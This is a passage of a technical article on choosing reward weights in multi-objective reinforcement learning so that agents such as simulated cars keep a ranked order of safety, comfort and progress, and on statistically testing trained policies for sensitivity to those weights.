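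*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2021) proved that such weights exist when an agent has a task of its own and an ethical objective ranked above it. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to any number of ranked objectives and applied it to a simulated car. The journal version, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026), also showed that the car behaves differently when its designers rank its objectives differently.

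### The largest ratio

The theorem covers problems with a finite number of states and actions. For any strict order of the objectives in such a problem, there are positive weights for which every policy that is best under the weighted sum is also best under the order.

The proof starts with two objectives, for example safety above progress. Set the weight on progress to 1 and call the weight on safety w. Let π be a policy that is as safe as possible, and let ρ be any policy that is less safe. Policy ρ may make more progress than π, but it always loses some safety. It scores lower than π when

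w > (progress of ρ − progress of π) / (safety of π − safety of ρ)

The numerator is the gain on the lower objective, and the denominator is the loss on the higher one. Each less safe policy has its own ratio, and w must exceed the largest ratio in every state the car can be in. A less safe policy can then never be best. Among equally safe policies, the weight on progress still favours the one that makes the most progress, so the whole order holds.

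At the busy crossing, crawling is the safest policy. Compared with crawling, slowing down saves 5 seconds per pass and adds one conflict per 1,000 passes, a ratio of 5. Late braking saves 6 seconds and adds three conflicts, a ratio of 2. Keeping speed saves 9 seconds and adds five conflicts, a ratio of 1.8. The largest ratio, 5, is the flip point between slowing down and crawling.

For three or more objectives, the proof works upwards from the bottom of the order. It first finds a weight that puts comfort above progress, then adds the two objectives together and treats the sum as a single lower objective when finding the safety weight.

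A largest ratio exists because a finite problem has a finite number of policies that don't randomise, whereas a car that can pick any speed has infinitely many. With the reward v − w·v² from the previous section, driving at speed v instead of standing still gains v and adds v² of risk. The ratio of gain to added risk is 1/v, which grows without limit as v approaches zero. No finite weight therefore keeps the car at a standstill, as strict priority for safety would require.

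Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues split the ethical objective into a penalty for breaking norms and a reward for praiseworthy acts. Their 2021 theorem also required a policy that does as well as possible on both at once, a condition they summarise as "ought implies can". If a car could let a pedestrian cross only by stopping where stopping is illegal, no policy would meet the condition and the theorem would not apply. The 2023 version avoids this problem by ranking one part of the objective above the other, because a strict order over a finite set of policies always has a best policy.

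### From a list of policies to a set of weights

The algorithm first computes the part of the convex hull that positive weights can reach. It then sorts them by the strict order and takes the one at the top, which Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues call the ethical policy. Finally it solves a *linear program*, a standard type of optimisation problem in which every formula is linear:

minimise w·V*

subject to w·V* ≥ w·V + ε for every other policy on the hull

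V* lists the totals the ethical policy earns on each objective, V does the same for another policy, and w·V is the weighted sum. The small positive number ε ensures that the ethical policy's weighted sum is strictly higher. All weights must be positive, and the weight on the car's own task stays at 1. The program minimises because Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues assume that giving rewards has a cost for the designer.

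They timed the algorithm on artificial grid problems with as many dimensions as objectives. With seven positions along each dimension, it took 6 seconds for four objectives, 49 for five, 696 for six and 17,272 (nearly five hours) for seven. Computing the convex hull took almost all of this time, and in the longest run the other two steps together took about a hundredth of a second. The largest grid had about 820,000 states, whereas a driving scene described by ten quantities with ten possible values each would have ten billion.

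When the designers change the order, the hull stays the same, and the algorithm has to repeat only the two quick steps. A regulator could therefore ask for the weights under several orders and compare the resulting policies with almost no extra computation.

### A car, two pedestrians and some bumps

The simulated car drives on a small grid towards a destination, at zero, one or two cells per step. Two pedestrians walk around the grid and choose at random which crosswalk to use. The car earns 14 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach the destination. It also loses 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy cell and 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian. The designers rank safety first, comfort second and achievement, the car's own task, last.

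The algorithm found 14 policies on the hull. The table compares the ethical policy with the one optimized only for reaching the destination, and gives the weights the linear program returned.

| | Achievement | Comfort | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, ethical policy | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, pure goal-seeking | 10 | −20 | −7.5 |
| Weight | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 |

With these weights, the ethical policy scores 6 and the goal-seeking policy about −9. A simple learning algorithm trained on the weighted reward learned the ethical policy, as the theorem predicts.

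The 2023 paper is inconsistent about the column order. Its notation puts comfort second and safety third, as in the table, but its prose attributes the −20 to safety. The notation is probably right. Bumps don't move, so a car that always takes the same route hits the same number of them every time, and −20 corresponds to exactly two bumps. Pedestrians move at random, so an average such as −7.5 is more plausible for safety.

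If so, the weights are in the reverse order of the priorities. Even if the labels are swapped, achievement still has the lowest priority and the largest weight. Anyone who read the weights as a ranking would conclude that the car puts arriving ahead of people's safety.

The order holds because hitting a pedestrian loses the car 5.5 weighted points, and no policy can gain more than 4 points of achievement over the ethical one. But the car behaves well only because the grid contains no shortcut that saves a single step at a small risk of hitting a pedestrian. Saving a step is worth 1 point, so with the same weights the car would take such a shortcut at any risk below 18%.

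The linear program's objective is also a flawed way to choose among weights that work. The ethical policy's totals are 6, 0 and 0, so w·V* equals 6 whatever the comfort and safety weights are. Minimising it therefore doesn't favour small weights over large ones, and 0.75 and 0.55 may not be the smallest that work. The problem would be worse if every safe route crossed one bump. The ethical policy's comfort total would then be −10, and the program could reduce w·V* without limit by raising the comfort weight, along with the safety weight to preserve the order. Minimising the sum of the weights would avoid both problems.

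### Where the guarantee stops

Computing the hull requires a complete model of the problem, including the probability of every move a pedestrian might make. Engineers have such a model for a grid they built themselves, but for a city they have only recordings and a simulator. Even perfect weights would therefore guarantee the order only in the simulated city.

The required weight also grows without limit as the difference in safety between options shrinks. Suppose a side street takes 60 seconds longer than the main road and reduces the chance of hitting someone by one in a million. The car will take the side street only if the safety weight makes hitting one person count for more than 60 million seconds of delay, or nearly two years. If the difference is one in a billion, the figure is about 1,900 years.

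Differences this small are also hard to measure. If the true risks were two in a million and one in a million, 100,000 simulated trips along each street would most likely contain no collision. The algorithm would then treat the streets as equally safe and choose the faster one.

The guarantee also doesn't carry over from one street to another. A safety weight of 6 guarantees that the car crawls at the busy crossing, but on the quiet street from the previous section the same weight makes it keep its speed, which is the last choice under the stated order.

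The linear program can handle several starting states, each with its own set of constraints, so designers could include both streets in one model. The weight would then have to be above 50. The guarantee would cover every street on the designers' list, but it could still fail on a street where conflicts are even rarer.

Choosing the smallest sufficient weight leaves very little margin for any of these errors. The 2021 paper illustrates this with a game in which rubbish blocks an agent's path. The agent can throw the rubbish at another agent, push it into a bin, or do neither.

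| Policy | Own task | Norm | Praiseworthy acts | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncivil | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Keeps the norm | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Civil | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weight of 0.71, which is 1.4% above the point where the ranking flips. At that weight, the civil policy scores 2.294 and the policy that only keeps the norm scores 2.27. Their agent learned the civil policy, but the lead is tiny. Under the randomised rule from the previous section, with a temperature of 1, an agent choosing among these policies would pick the civil one only about half the time.

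The theorem does not require such a low weight. At 1.4, the civil policy is still best, and the weight could fall by half before the agent stopped binning the rubbish. In an order with three or more levels, only the top weight can be raised this freely. For example, comfort needs a weight high enough to outrank progress, but if designers raise it too far without also raising the safety weight, comfort starts to outweigh safety.

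The guarantee is also useful only if people want the stated order. The grid has a route that harms nobody. Where every route carries some risk, the ethical policy under that order is never to drive, and the algorithm would compute weights that kept the car parked.

### Searching for the weight by training

The exact method can't handle problems as large as driving. Rodríguez Soto, López Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2023) extended it to several agents learning together, which makes the computation even harder. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaced the hull and the linear program with repeated training of neural networks.

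They tested this on a game with more than 10⁶⁴ possible states. Five agents gather apples, and each needs 40 to survive. An efficient agent has an 85% chance of picking up an apple when it tries and an inefficient one has a 15% chance, so the inefficient agents survive only if the others donate to a shared box. The ethical reward adds 0.7 for donating a surplus apple and subtracts 1 for taking one from the box without needing it.

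Mayoral-Macau and colleagues first trained the agents with an algorithm that ranks the objectives directly, and recorded their total ethical reward. Then they searched for the lowest weight on the ethical reward that would match this total in an ordinary weighted sum. They began with a range from 0 to 10 and trained agents with a weight of 5. If the ethical total came within 4 points of the target, they kept the lower half of the range, and otherwise the upper half. After six rounds, they had a weight of 2.5 for a version of the game with two efficient agents and 1.72 for a version with four.

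To check the weights, they trained new agents on the weighted reward with a different learning algorithm. All five agents survived in 100% of games in the first version and 98% in the second. With the ethical weight set to zero, the survival rates were 10% and 66%. This is encouraging, particularly because Booth and colleagues found that rewards tuned for one algorithm often fail with another.

But the approximate method's guarantee is much weaker than these figures suggest. In the exact single-agent theorem, every best policy respects the order. The approximate method aims for a game in which at least one *Nash equilibrium* (a combination of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own) respects the order. Other equilibria may not, and the agents could settle on one of those.

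The search also assumes that every weight below some threshold fails and every weight above it works, and it trains agents only once at each weight. One unlucky run could make a good weight look bad, and the search would then discard the half of the range that contained the answer. The known gaps between failing and passing weights are also small, at 7% in the first version (2.34 failed and 2.5 passed) and 10% in the second (1.56 failed and 1.72 passed).

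The test can also miss a change in who benefits, because it adds up the ethical reward of all the agents. In the second version of the game, the new agents earned almost exactly the same ethical total as the reference agents. But the one inefficient agent scored −18.1 on its individual objective, compared with −7.9 under the reference policy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues explain that the efficient agents had learned to gather more apples, which left fewer for the inefficient ones. The stated order still held, because the inefficient agent nearly always survived and its individual score ranks below the ethical objective. Someone designing a driving reward could overlook the same kind of change if a single safety total covered both cyclists and passengers.

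The required weight also depends on the environment. The two versions differ only in how many agents are efficient, yet a weight of 1.875 worked in one and failed in the other, while 2.5 worked in both. By analogy, a team designing for several cities could run the search in each one, using seven training runs per city, and choose the highest weight it found.

### One street or every gamble

The theorem appears to contradict the first section's result that no single reward can represent a strict order. Shakerinava and colleagues derive a version of that result for an outcome so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. They call this assumption Safety First and prove that it requires a reward made of two numbers. The first is minus the probability of the unsafe outcome. The second is the ordinary expected reward, counting only trips that end safely. Policies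 are compared on the second number only when they tie on the first.

Suppose completing a trip earns 25 points, but attempting it carries a 1% risk of a crash. The attempt scores −0.01 for crashes and 24.75 for expected progress. Staying parked scores 0 on both, so it ranks higher because the crash scores are compared first. Unlike the CIRL reward, this example gives no credit for progress made before a crash.

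Both results are correct because they address different problems. Shakerinava and colleagues want a reward that ranks every gamble correctly in every environment, while ethical embedding only has to rank the right policy first in one environment. A strict order and a heavily weighted sum disagree only when a difference in safety is small enough. A finite problem has a smallest nonzero difference, so a large enough weight preserves the order. Shakerinava and colleagues note that a single-number reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

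An example from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues shows what the narrower guarantee omits. They score four actions on three objectives, labelled in the table as safety, comfort and progress, in that order of priority.

| Action | Safety | Comfort | Progress | Sum with weights 1, 1, 1 | Sum with weights 4, 3, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 15 | 47 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 7 | 33 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 26 |
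| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 15 |

The strict order ranks the actions A, B, C, D. Equal weights satisfy the theorem because they put A first, but they put B last. If training failed to discover A, a car with equal weights would choose C, which has a safety score of 2, over B, which has a score of 8. Weights that guarantee the correct best policy can therefore still steer an imperfectly trained car towards the wrong second-best policy.

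Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest the weights 4, 3 and 1, which rank all four actions correctly but misrank some gambles. A 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of D has an average safety score of 4.4, well below B's, but its weighted sum is 34.2, above B's 33. Larger weights would correct this case but would still misrank a gamble with a smaller chance of D.

Shakerinava and colleagues also prove that, without the continuity axiom, a finite problem with ranked rewards still has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, as long as later rewards are discounted. They note that strict orders suit only objectives that people would refuse to trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon in practice.

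### One very large penalty

Engineers often skip all of this and give collisions an enormous penalty. The ratio formula shows how large it has to be, without any need to compute the hull. Let G be the largest difference that the lower objectives could make to the total over a whole trip, and let d be the smallest difference in collision risk between any two policies that aren't equally safe. No ratio can exceed G/d, so any penalty above

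G / d

guarantees the order. At the busy crossing, G is 9 seconds and d is one conflict, which gives a safe weight of anything above 9. The exact threshold is 5. On the quiet street the bound is 90 and the threshold is 50. The shortcut overshoots in both cases, but by less than a factor of two.

In a simulator without randomness, a policy either crashes or doesn't, so d equals 1 and the penalty only has to be larger than G. With randomness, d can be tiny. Suppose the other rewards add up to between −1 and +1 per step, and a trip lasts a minute, or 600 steps. Then G is 1,200. The penalty must be above 120,000 if collision risks differ by at least one percentage point, and above 1.2 billion if they can differ by as little as one in a million. A discount factor of 0.99 would cut G to 200 at most, but it would also shrink the penalty for a collision later in the trip.

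With more than two levels, the required weights grow multiplicatively. Suppose that progress totals span 100 points, comfort totals span 50, and unequal comfort totals differ by at least 0.01. Comfort then needs a weight of 10,000 to outrank progress. Progress and weighted comfort together span 100 + 50 × 10,000 = 500,100 points. If unequal collision risks differ by at least 0.001, safety needs a weight of about 500 million to outrank both.

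Penalties of this size make learning much harder. Apart from clipping and cars that learn never to move, the main problem is noise. With a penalty of 120,000 and a 1% risk of collision, the total for a trip has a standard deviation of about 12,000 points, ten times the full range of the other rewards. Engineers would need nearly six million trips to estimate a policy's average total with a standard error of 5 points, about the precision needed to notice a modest gain in comfort. The car may learn to avoid collisions but almost nothing else about driving well.

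Mayoral-Macau and colleagues saw a mild form of this with far smaller weights. Ethical weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' success at gathering apples and added very little to their ethical reward. They advise using the lowest weight that works, which conflicts with the need for a margin. A reasonable compromise is to multiply the threshold by a chosen factor, such as two, and check that the lower objectives haven't suffered.

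Designers can also use the formula in reverse to find out what an affordable penalty achieves. A less safe policy can be best only if its gains elsewhere, which are at most G, make up for the penalty w times the extra risk. The best policy's collision risk is therefore never more than

G / w

above the lowest risk available. With G at 1,200 and a penalty of 120,000, that is one percentage point per trip. This limit needs no list of policies and no smallest difference in risk. It holds on any street where the other rewards stay within G, and for a car that can choose any speed. It promises less than strict priority, but engineers can state it in advance, and other people can judge whether one percentage point is acceptable. For a trip through a city it clearly isn't, and a limit of one in a million brings back the penalty of 1.2 billion.

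## Testing a trained policy for sensitivity to its weights

Computed weights guarantee an order of priorities only for the best policy in a model that the designers know completely. A car runs the policy that training produced, which may be much worse than the best one, so that policy has to be tested. The basic test is to change the weights, train again and see whether the car still protects the same people. But results also differ between random seeds, and a tester who ignores this may mistake chance results, good or bad, for effects of the weights.

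### Writing a test that a car can fail

A tester should first rewrite the priority as a comparison with a pass mark. For example, "cyclists come before punctuality", which no car can fail, could become "when the car must either wait behind a cyclist or overtake with less than 1.5 metres to spare, it waits at least 90% of the time". The tester has to set the pass mark before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a mark afterwards that the car happens to meet.

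The next choice is how far to move the weights. The range should be a ratio, like a weight margin, so that each weight changes by the same factor in both directions. Halving and doubling a weight of 0.8 gives 0.4 and 1.6. Subtracting and adding 0.4 gives 0.4 and 1.2, which halves the weight in one direction but multiplies it by only 1.5 in the other. For a weight picked by hand, a factor of two each way is a modest range.

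The engineers then train new policies at each setting, using several seeds, and run all of them through the same conflict scenes. The starting positions, speeds and road users must be identical so that no policy gets easier traffic.

Some scenes should come in pairs that differ in one detail. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained policies on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, and built 63 scenes in which a car on a side road with a give-way line meets a car on the main road. No cars collided, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road wrongly gave way. When the researchers hid the lines from the policy and repeated the scenes, only one result changed, so the policy was making little or no use of the lines.

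A similar pair could test whether a policy gives priority to people, with a pedestrian in one case and an object of the same size and speed in the other. The Tartu policy would have to treat the two alike, because its inputs include each object's size and speed but not its type.

The tester also needs to count harm separately for each group of road users, because a total can hide differences like those between Geisslinger's selfish and survey-weighted planners. Counting collisions alone may not be enough. On three standard sets of CARLA routes, Sisask and colleagues' better policy had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, and a single collision is too few to estimate a rate. Near misses are more common, so the tester can count those too.

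Near misses are also useful when simulated people can't react. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes another simulator in which pedestrians and cyclists only replay recorded movements, so some of the people hit would have moved out of the way in real life.

### Separating the weights from the seeds

Suppose engineers train four cars at each of three cyclist weights and run each car through 200 overtaking scenes. The results below are invented. They give the *flip rate*, which is the share of conflict scenes in which a car breaks the stated order, in this case by overtaking a cyclist too closely.

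| Cyclist weight | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 48% | 12% | 39% | 5% | 26% |
| As designed | 7% | 4% | 42% | 3% | 14% |
| Double | 3% | 5% | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The means fall steadily as the weight rises, but this is not clear evidence that the weight matters, because the seeds also make a large difference. The variance between seeds within a row averages about 262, a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If the weight had no effect, the means of four seeds would still vary, with an expected variance of 262/4, or about 65. The actual variance of the three means is 121, or 1.9 times as large. Under the usual statistical assumptions, chance would produce a ratio that high about one time in five.

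The results for individual cars are more informative than the means. With a pass mark of 10%, one car in four fails at the designed weight, three in four fail at half that weight, and none fails at double. The car trained with seed 4 keeps the priority even at half the weight, while the car trained with seed 3 fails at the designed weight, so an engineer who trained only one car could have reached either result.

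A useful report therefore gives the flip rate for every setting and seed. It also gives the nearest flip, which is the smallest change in a weight, expressed as a ratio, at which any car fails. Here the nearest flip is 1, because one car fails with the weights unchanged.

Showing that a reward reliably produces the right order takes many seeds. If five cars trained from different seeds all pass, the true share of failing cars could be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Ten passes out of ten lower that limit to 26%, and 59 out of 59 lower it to 5%. Running each car through more scenes doesn't help, because the uncertainty is about which cars the training will produce.

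Someone approving one finished car can test that car directly. The random seeds used in training matter when the developers train a replacement policy, which they may do for every software update.

Published studies rarely use enough seeds to establish whether a policy is sensitive to its weights. The overall score of Distelzweig and colleagues' simpler policy had a standard deviation of 2.6 points in one kind of traffic, but with only three training runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 16. The study reports a spread only for the overall scores, and the separate collision rates appear to come from a single run.

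Surmann and colleagues used ten seeds, but their average driving score of 42 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 17, is taken over all the seeds, seven scenarios and 540 sets of passenger weights. Averaging each agent's scores over the scenarios and weights would give one number per seed, and the spread of those ten numbers would show how much the seed matters.

### How many runs are enough

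If a policy succeeds with probability p, the success rate measured over n independent runs has a standard error of

√(p·(1 − p) / n)

If a policy succeeds 80% of the time, its success rate measured over 100 runs has a standard error of 4 percentage points. The difference between two such policies has a standard error of 5.7 points, so their measured rates must differ by about 11 points before a tester can be reasonably confident that the policies differ. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points requires about 1,000 runs of each policy.

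Collisions are rarer, so measuring their rate takes far more runs. A car with a collision rate of r completes n runs without a collision with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. So 3,000 runs without a collision show only that a car's rate is probably below one in 1,000. Supporting the limit of one in a million from the previous section would take three million runs without a collision. Telling a rate of one in 1,000 from two in 1,000 takes about 23,500 runs of each policy.

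Testing the policy in conflict scenes reduces the number of runs needed. If one kind of conflict occurs once in 1,000 trips and causes all the harm, 3,000 runs through such scenes without harm support an upper limit of one harmful trip in a million. This conclusion depends on an accurate estimate of how often the conflict occurs, and it assumes that the tester has thought of every dangerous situation.

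Using the same scenes for every policy also makes comparisons more precise. When Distelzweig and colleagues cut the collision penalty to a tenth, at-fault collisions rose from 37 to 49 in 1,000 scenes. If the two policies had driven separate sets of scenes, this gap would be 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. But they drove the same scenes, so a tester can count the scenes in which only one policy crashed. If the lighter penalty led to 12 new crashes and prevented none, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in 2,000. If it led to 40 new crashes and prevented 28, chance would produce a split at least that lopsided about 18% of the time. Both cases fit the published totals, so testers should also publish the scene-by-scene counts.

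### The oversteer study

Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, carried out a test of this kind on an emergency manoeuvre. Oversteer happens when the rear tyres lose their grip and the car turns more than the driver intended. In their simulator, a sideways kick sends the car into a skid on a slippery three-lane road, with up to two obstacles 30 to 70 metres ahead. The policy has to regain control and miss them. Its reward is

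R = λ₁·(safe distance) + λ₂·(progress) + λ₃·(auxiliary) + terminal

The auxiliary component is the sum of four scores, for staying near the original path, keeping acceleration low, limiting the skid and steering gently. The terminal reward is +50 for regaining grip and −50 for hitting an obstacle, leaving the road or spinning. Lee and Kong gave safe distance a weight of 0.8, two thirds of the total, and set the other two weights to 0.2 each. They explain that safe distance gets the largest share because the task is safety-critical. They then changed one weight at a time, trained a new policy for each change and ran it for 100 episodes. The nominal policy, trained on the original weights, ran for 500 episodes.

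| Weight changed | New value | Success rate | Change from nominal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.8% | – |
| Safe distance | 0.4 | 78% | −3.8 |
| Safe distance | 1.2 | 65% | −16.8 |
| Progress | 0.1 | 59% | −22.8 |
| Progress | 0.3 | 73% | −8.8 |
| Auxiliary | 0.1 | 38% | −43.8 |
| Auxiliary | 0.3 | 66% | −15.8 |

The paper gives the changes as percentages of the nominal rate, so its figure for the worst case is −53.5%.

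At a success rate of 81.8%, 100 episodes give a standard error of about 3.9 points, so two policies tested on 100 episodes each would have to differ by roughly 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The nominal policy was tested on more episodes, so a difference of about 9 points from it is enough. The drop to 78% could easily be luck, and the drop to 73% is borderline. The other four drops are too large to explain by the choice of episodes.

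Those four policies are worse than the nominal one, but this doesn't prove that the weights made them worse. Lee and Kong report one success rate per setting and no seeds. They averaged five training runs when they compared training methods, and doing the same here would have shown whether a 16-point difference is unusual between two cars trained with the same reward. The drop of 44 points is probably too large to be random variation in training. Halving the auxiliary weight lowered the success rate about as much as cutting the road's grip by a fifth, which reduced the nominal policy's success rate to 37%.

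The nominal policy also had almost no room to improve. Of its 91 failures, 87 were in scenes where the obstacles made a collision physically unavoidable, so a perfect policy could have succeeded in only 413 of the 500 episodes, or 82.6%. Changing the weights could therefore raise the success rate by less than one percentage point but could lower it by much more, which makes it unsurprising that the original weights performed best.

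The unavoidable scenes also add noise. In a random draw of 100 scenes, the number of unavoidable ones has a standard deviation of about 3.8, which accounts for nearly all of the nominal policy's 3.9-point standard error. Running every policy through the same avoidable scenes would remove most of that noise without extra driving.

The ranges of the scores make the result for the auxiliary weight less surprising. The safe-distance score ranges from −1 to 1, so with a weight of 0.8 it can change the reward by up to 1.6 points per step. The auxiliary component is the sum of four scores with the same range, so with a weight of 0.2 it can also change the reward by up to 1.6 points. Safe distance therefore has two thirds of the total weight but the same maximum effect on the reward as the auxiliary component.

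For questions about priorities, the study's largest gap is in what it measured. The ±50 terminal reward stayed fixed throughout, so the test never changed the penalty for a crash. The success rate also combines three kinds of failure. The policies with 65% and 66% success might therefore fail differently, with one mostly spinning to a halt on an empty road and the other hitting the vehicle ahead. The success rate measures whether the car gets through, which is what Lee and Kong wanted to know, but not who was put at risk when it didn't.

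### Choosing which weights to change together

Lee and Kong varied one weight at a time. This design requires the fewest new settings, two for each weight, and makes it clear which weight caused a change. But it misses flips that occur only when several weights change together, like the one at the pedestrian crossing when the safety and delay weights both changed by a factor of 1.5.

A full grid tests every combination of settings, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of settings. Distelzweig and colleagues' simulated drivers have ten adjustable reward settings, and each training run takes about 20 hours on eight graphics processors. Changing one setting at a time, with three levels each and five seeds, would take 105 runs, or about three months. A full grid at three levels has 59,049 combinations and would take 135 years on the same machines, even with one seed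 each.

Random sampling is a compromise. The engineers draw many combinations of weights and calculate how much of the variation in the results each weight explains. The standard measures are *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. The first-order index for a weight w is

variance of the average result at each value of w / variance of all results

The total index also includes w's effects in combination with other weights. Suppose that two weights each have an even chance of changing, and that the order flips only if both do. The order then flips in a quarter of the combinations. Each weight alone accounts for a third of the variance, which is its first-order index, and the interaction between them accounts for the remaining third, so each total index is two thirds. Changing one weight at a time would have found no flips.

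Sobol indices show which weights matter over a chosen range, but not how small a change in the weights would flip one of the policy's decisions. They can also be badly wrong if the engineers ignore the random seeds used in training, because differences between training runs then look like complicated interactions between weights and inflate the total indices.

Multi-criteria decision analysis, a field that helps people choose between options with several merits and drawbacks, has methods that need no new training. One finds the smallest change in the weights that reverses a ranking. In the speed-bump example from the first section, the car brakes until the speed weight has grown by a factor of nearly 2.9. But if the speed weight grows by a factor k while the cost and comfort weights shrink by the same factor, the choice flips when

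0.54·k = 1.54 / k

which gives k = 1.69. The true margin is therefore much smaller than the one-weight test suggests.

Another method, stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, calculates the share of all possible weight combinations that supports each choice. If all combinations of speed, cost and comfort weights that add up to one are equally likely, braking is best for 43% of them. That figure depends heavily on the assumption, because nobody has proposed most of those combinations. A more meaningful version would use the weights of actual people, such as the participants in Geisslinger's survey, and report how many of them would support what the car does.

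| Design | Settings for 3 weights | Settings for 10 weights | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight at a time, three levels | 7 | 21 | Flips that need several weights to change |
| Full grid, three levels | 27 | 59,049 | Flips between the grid points |
| Sobol indices, with a base sample of 500 | 2,500 | 6,000 | The distance to the nearest flip |
| Smallest reversing change, or share of weight space | No new training | No new training | Policies that nobody has trained |

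An engineer can usually guess the most dangerous combination of weights for an ethical priority, which is a lower weight on the protected objective and higher weights on all the others. Testing that combination at factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 2 adds only three settings to a one-at-a-time design. The guess can be wrong, though. Lee and Kong's car did worse when they raised the safe-distance weight, and they suggest that the policy may have become too cautious to recover from the skid.

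### Giving the policy its weights as an input

A *weight-conditioned policy*, such as those of Distelzweig and colleagues and Surmann and colleagues, takes its reward weights as inputs, which avoids most of the retraining. At the start of each training episode, the software draws new weights at random, feeds them to the network and uses them to calculate the reward. The network learns to drive differently for each set of weights. After training, a tester can test thousands of settings by changing the inputs.

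Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, used this approach over 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving. The network's inputs set both the driving style and the type of road user, so the same network can control a car, lorry, cyclist or pedestrian.

Sisask and colleagues built a smaller system with the same design and tested whether the weights affected the cars' behavior. They recorded the last tenth of training, when each car had its own random weights. Cars with a very low weight on leaving the road did so more often, but raising the weight above 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, made no difference. An engineer who tested only 0.5 and 1 would therefore have missed the effect.

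The collision weight had a strong effect at the low end. About 19% of pairs of cars included at least one with a collision weight below 0.1, and these pairs accounted for 49% of the collisions. They crashed about four times as often as the other pairs, and pairs in which both cars had such low weights crashed about 13 times as often. How often a car crashes depends on the weights of the drivers around it as well as its own, so a sweep should keep the surrounding traffic the same at every setting.

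Part of this effect may come from a simulator rule that a collision ends a car's run only if the car's collision weight is at least 0.5. Below that, the car keeps driving, earns more reward and can crash again. Moving the weight from 0.49 to 0.51 therefore changes both the penalty for a crash and whether the crash ends the run, so any jump in behaviour near 0.5 would be hard to interpret.

Some behaviour, such as giving way to pedestrians, has no reward component and so no weight of its own to vary. The car still stopped for a waiting pedestrian in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the person in 71% and drove across in front in 15%. Any yielding is a by-product of other parts of the car's training. The researchers tested this at only one setting of the weights, so changing the comfort or lane weights might alter it.

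Surmann and colleagues moved each of their four style weights through six levels and drove 20 episodes at each, 480 in all. A statistical test of the averages at weights 0 and 1 confirmed that the weights change the driving style. But the weights add up to one, so raising the speed weight from 0 to 1 also removes all weight from comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness, and the test measures only the combined effect. It also doesn't measure the effect of safety priorities, because they didn't vary the collision penalty.

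*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) varies the collision penalty for a simulated lorry driving three kilometres of motorway. One reward component gives €4.41 for arriving and subtracts €1,000 for a collision. The other two subtract the driver's wages and the cost of electricity. The researchers tested 500 evenly spaced sets of weights for these components, with five episodes each, and plotted the best trade-offs between wages and energy.

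Pathare and colleagues plotted only policies that had no collisions in their five episodes. Five clean episodes are very weak evidence of safety, since a lorry that crashed on one trip in ten would pass this check 59% of the time. The filter also removes the results that matter most for testing a priority. The researchers had a good reason for the filter, because an early crash stops the wages and the electricity bill and so looks cheap on the plot. But for the same reason, crashing becomes the best policy at some safety weight. A tester looking for a flip would want to keep the policies that crashed and plot them separately.

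An ordinary trip costs about €3.74 in wages and electricity. If those two components have equal weights, an immediate crash scores better than a completed trip once the safety weight falls below about 0.002 of the total. With 500 evenly spaced settings, neighbouring weights are about 0.03 apart, so only settings with a safety weight of zero would fall below that threshold. Weights spaced by ratio, such as 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, would show much more about how the policy behaves near it.

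On an empty road, there is also a large gap in average speed between the plotted policies. Two of them average less than 2 metres per second and never arrive, while the next slowest averages 19 and always arrives. Part of the gap comes from how policies are selected for the plot. A lorry that runs out of time costs the same in wages at any speed, so of the policies that run out of time, only those using the least energy stay on the plot. Plotting the average speed at all 500 settings would show whether the lorry slows down gradually or suddenly as the weights change.

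Their lorry also has a separate safety filter that blocks lane changes when the gaps are too small. The filter stays on whatever the weights are, so the sweep tests both together. The researchers found fewer collision-free policies without the filter. Running the sweep with and without it would show a tester what the weights achieve alone.

### Checking that the shortcut is faithful

A weight-conditioned policy may not drive like a policy trained at one fixed set of weights. A single network has to learn many driving styles, and only a little of its training happens near any one set of weights. Networks also tend to behave similarly at nearby weights, which can shift the point where the driving behaviour flips or make the change more gradual.

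In simple problems, a tester can compare the policy with a known answer. Friedman and Fontaine (2018), in *Generalizing Across Multi-Objective Reward Functions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move a particle 90 units along a line, with a weight w on saving time and 1 − w on saving fuel. Ignoring discounting, the best plan is to accelerate fully for a time a, coast, and then brake fully for the same time, where

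a = √(90·w / (2 − w))

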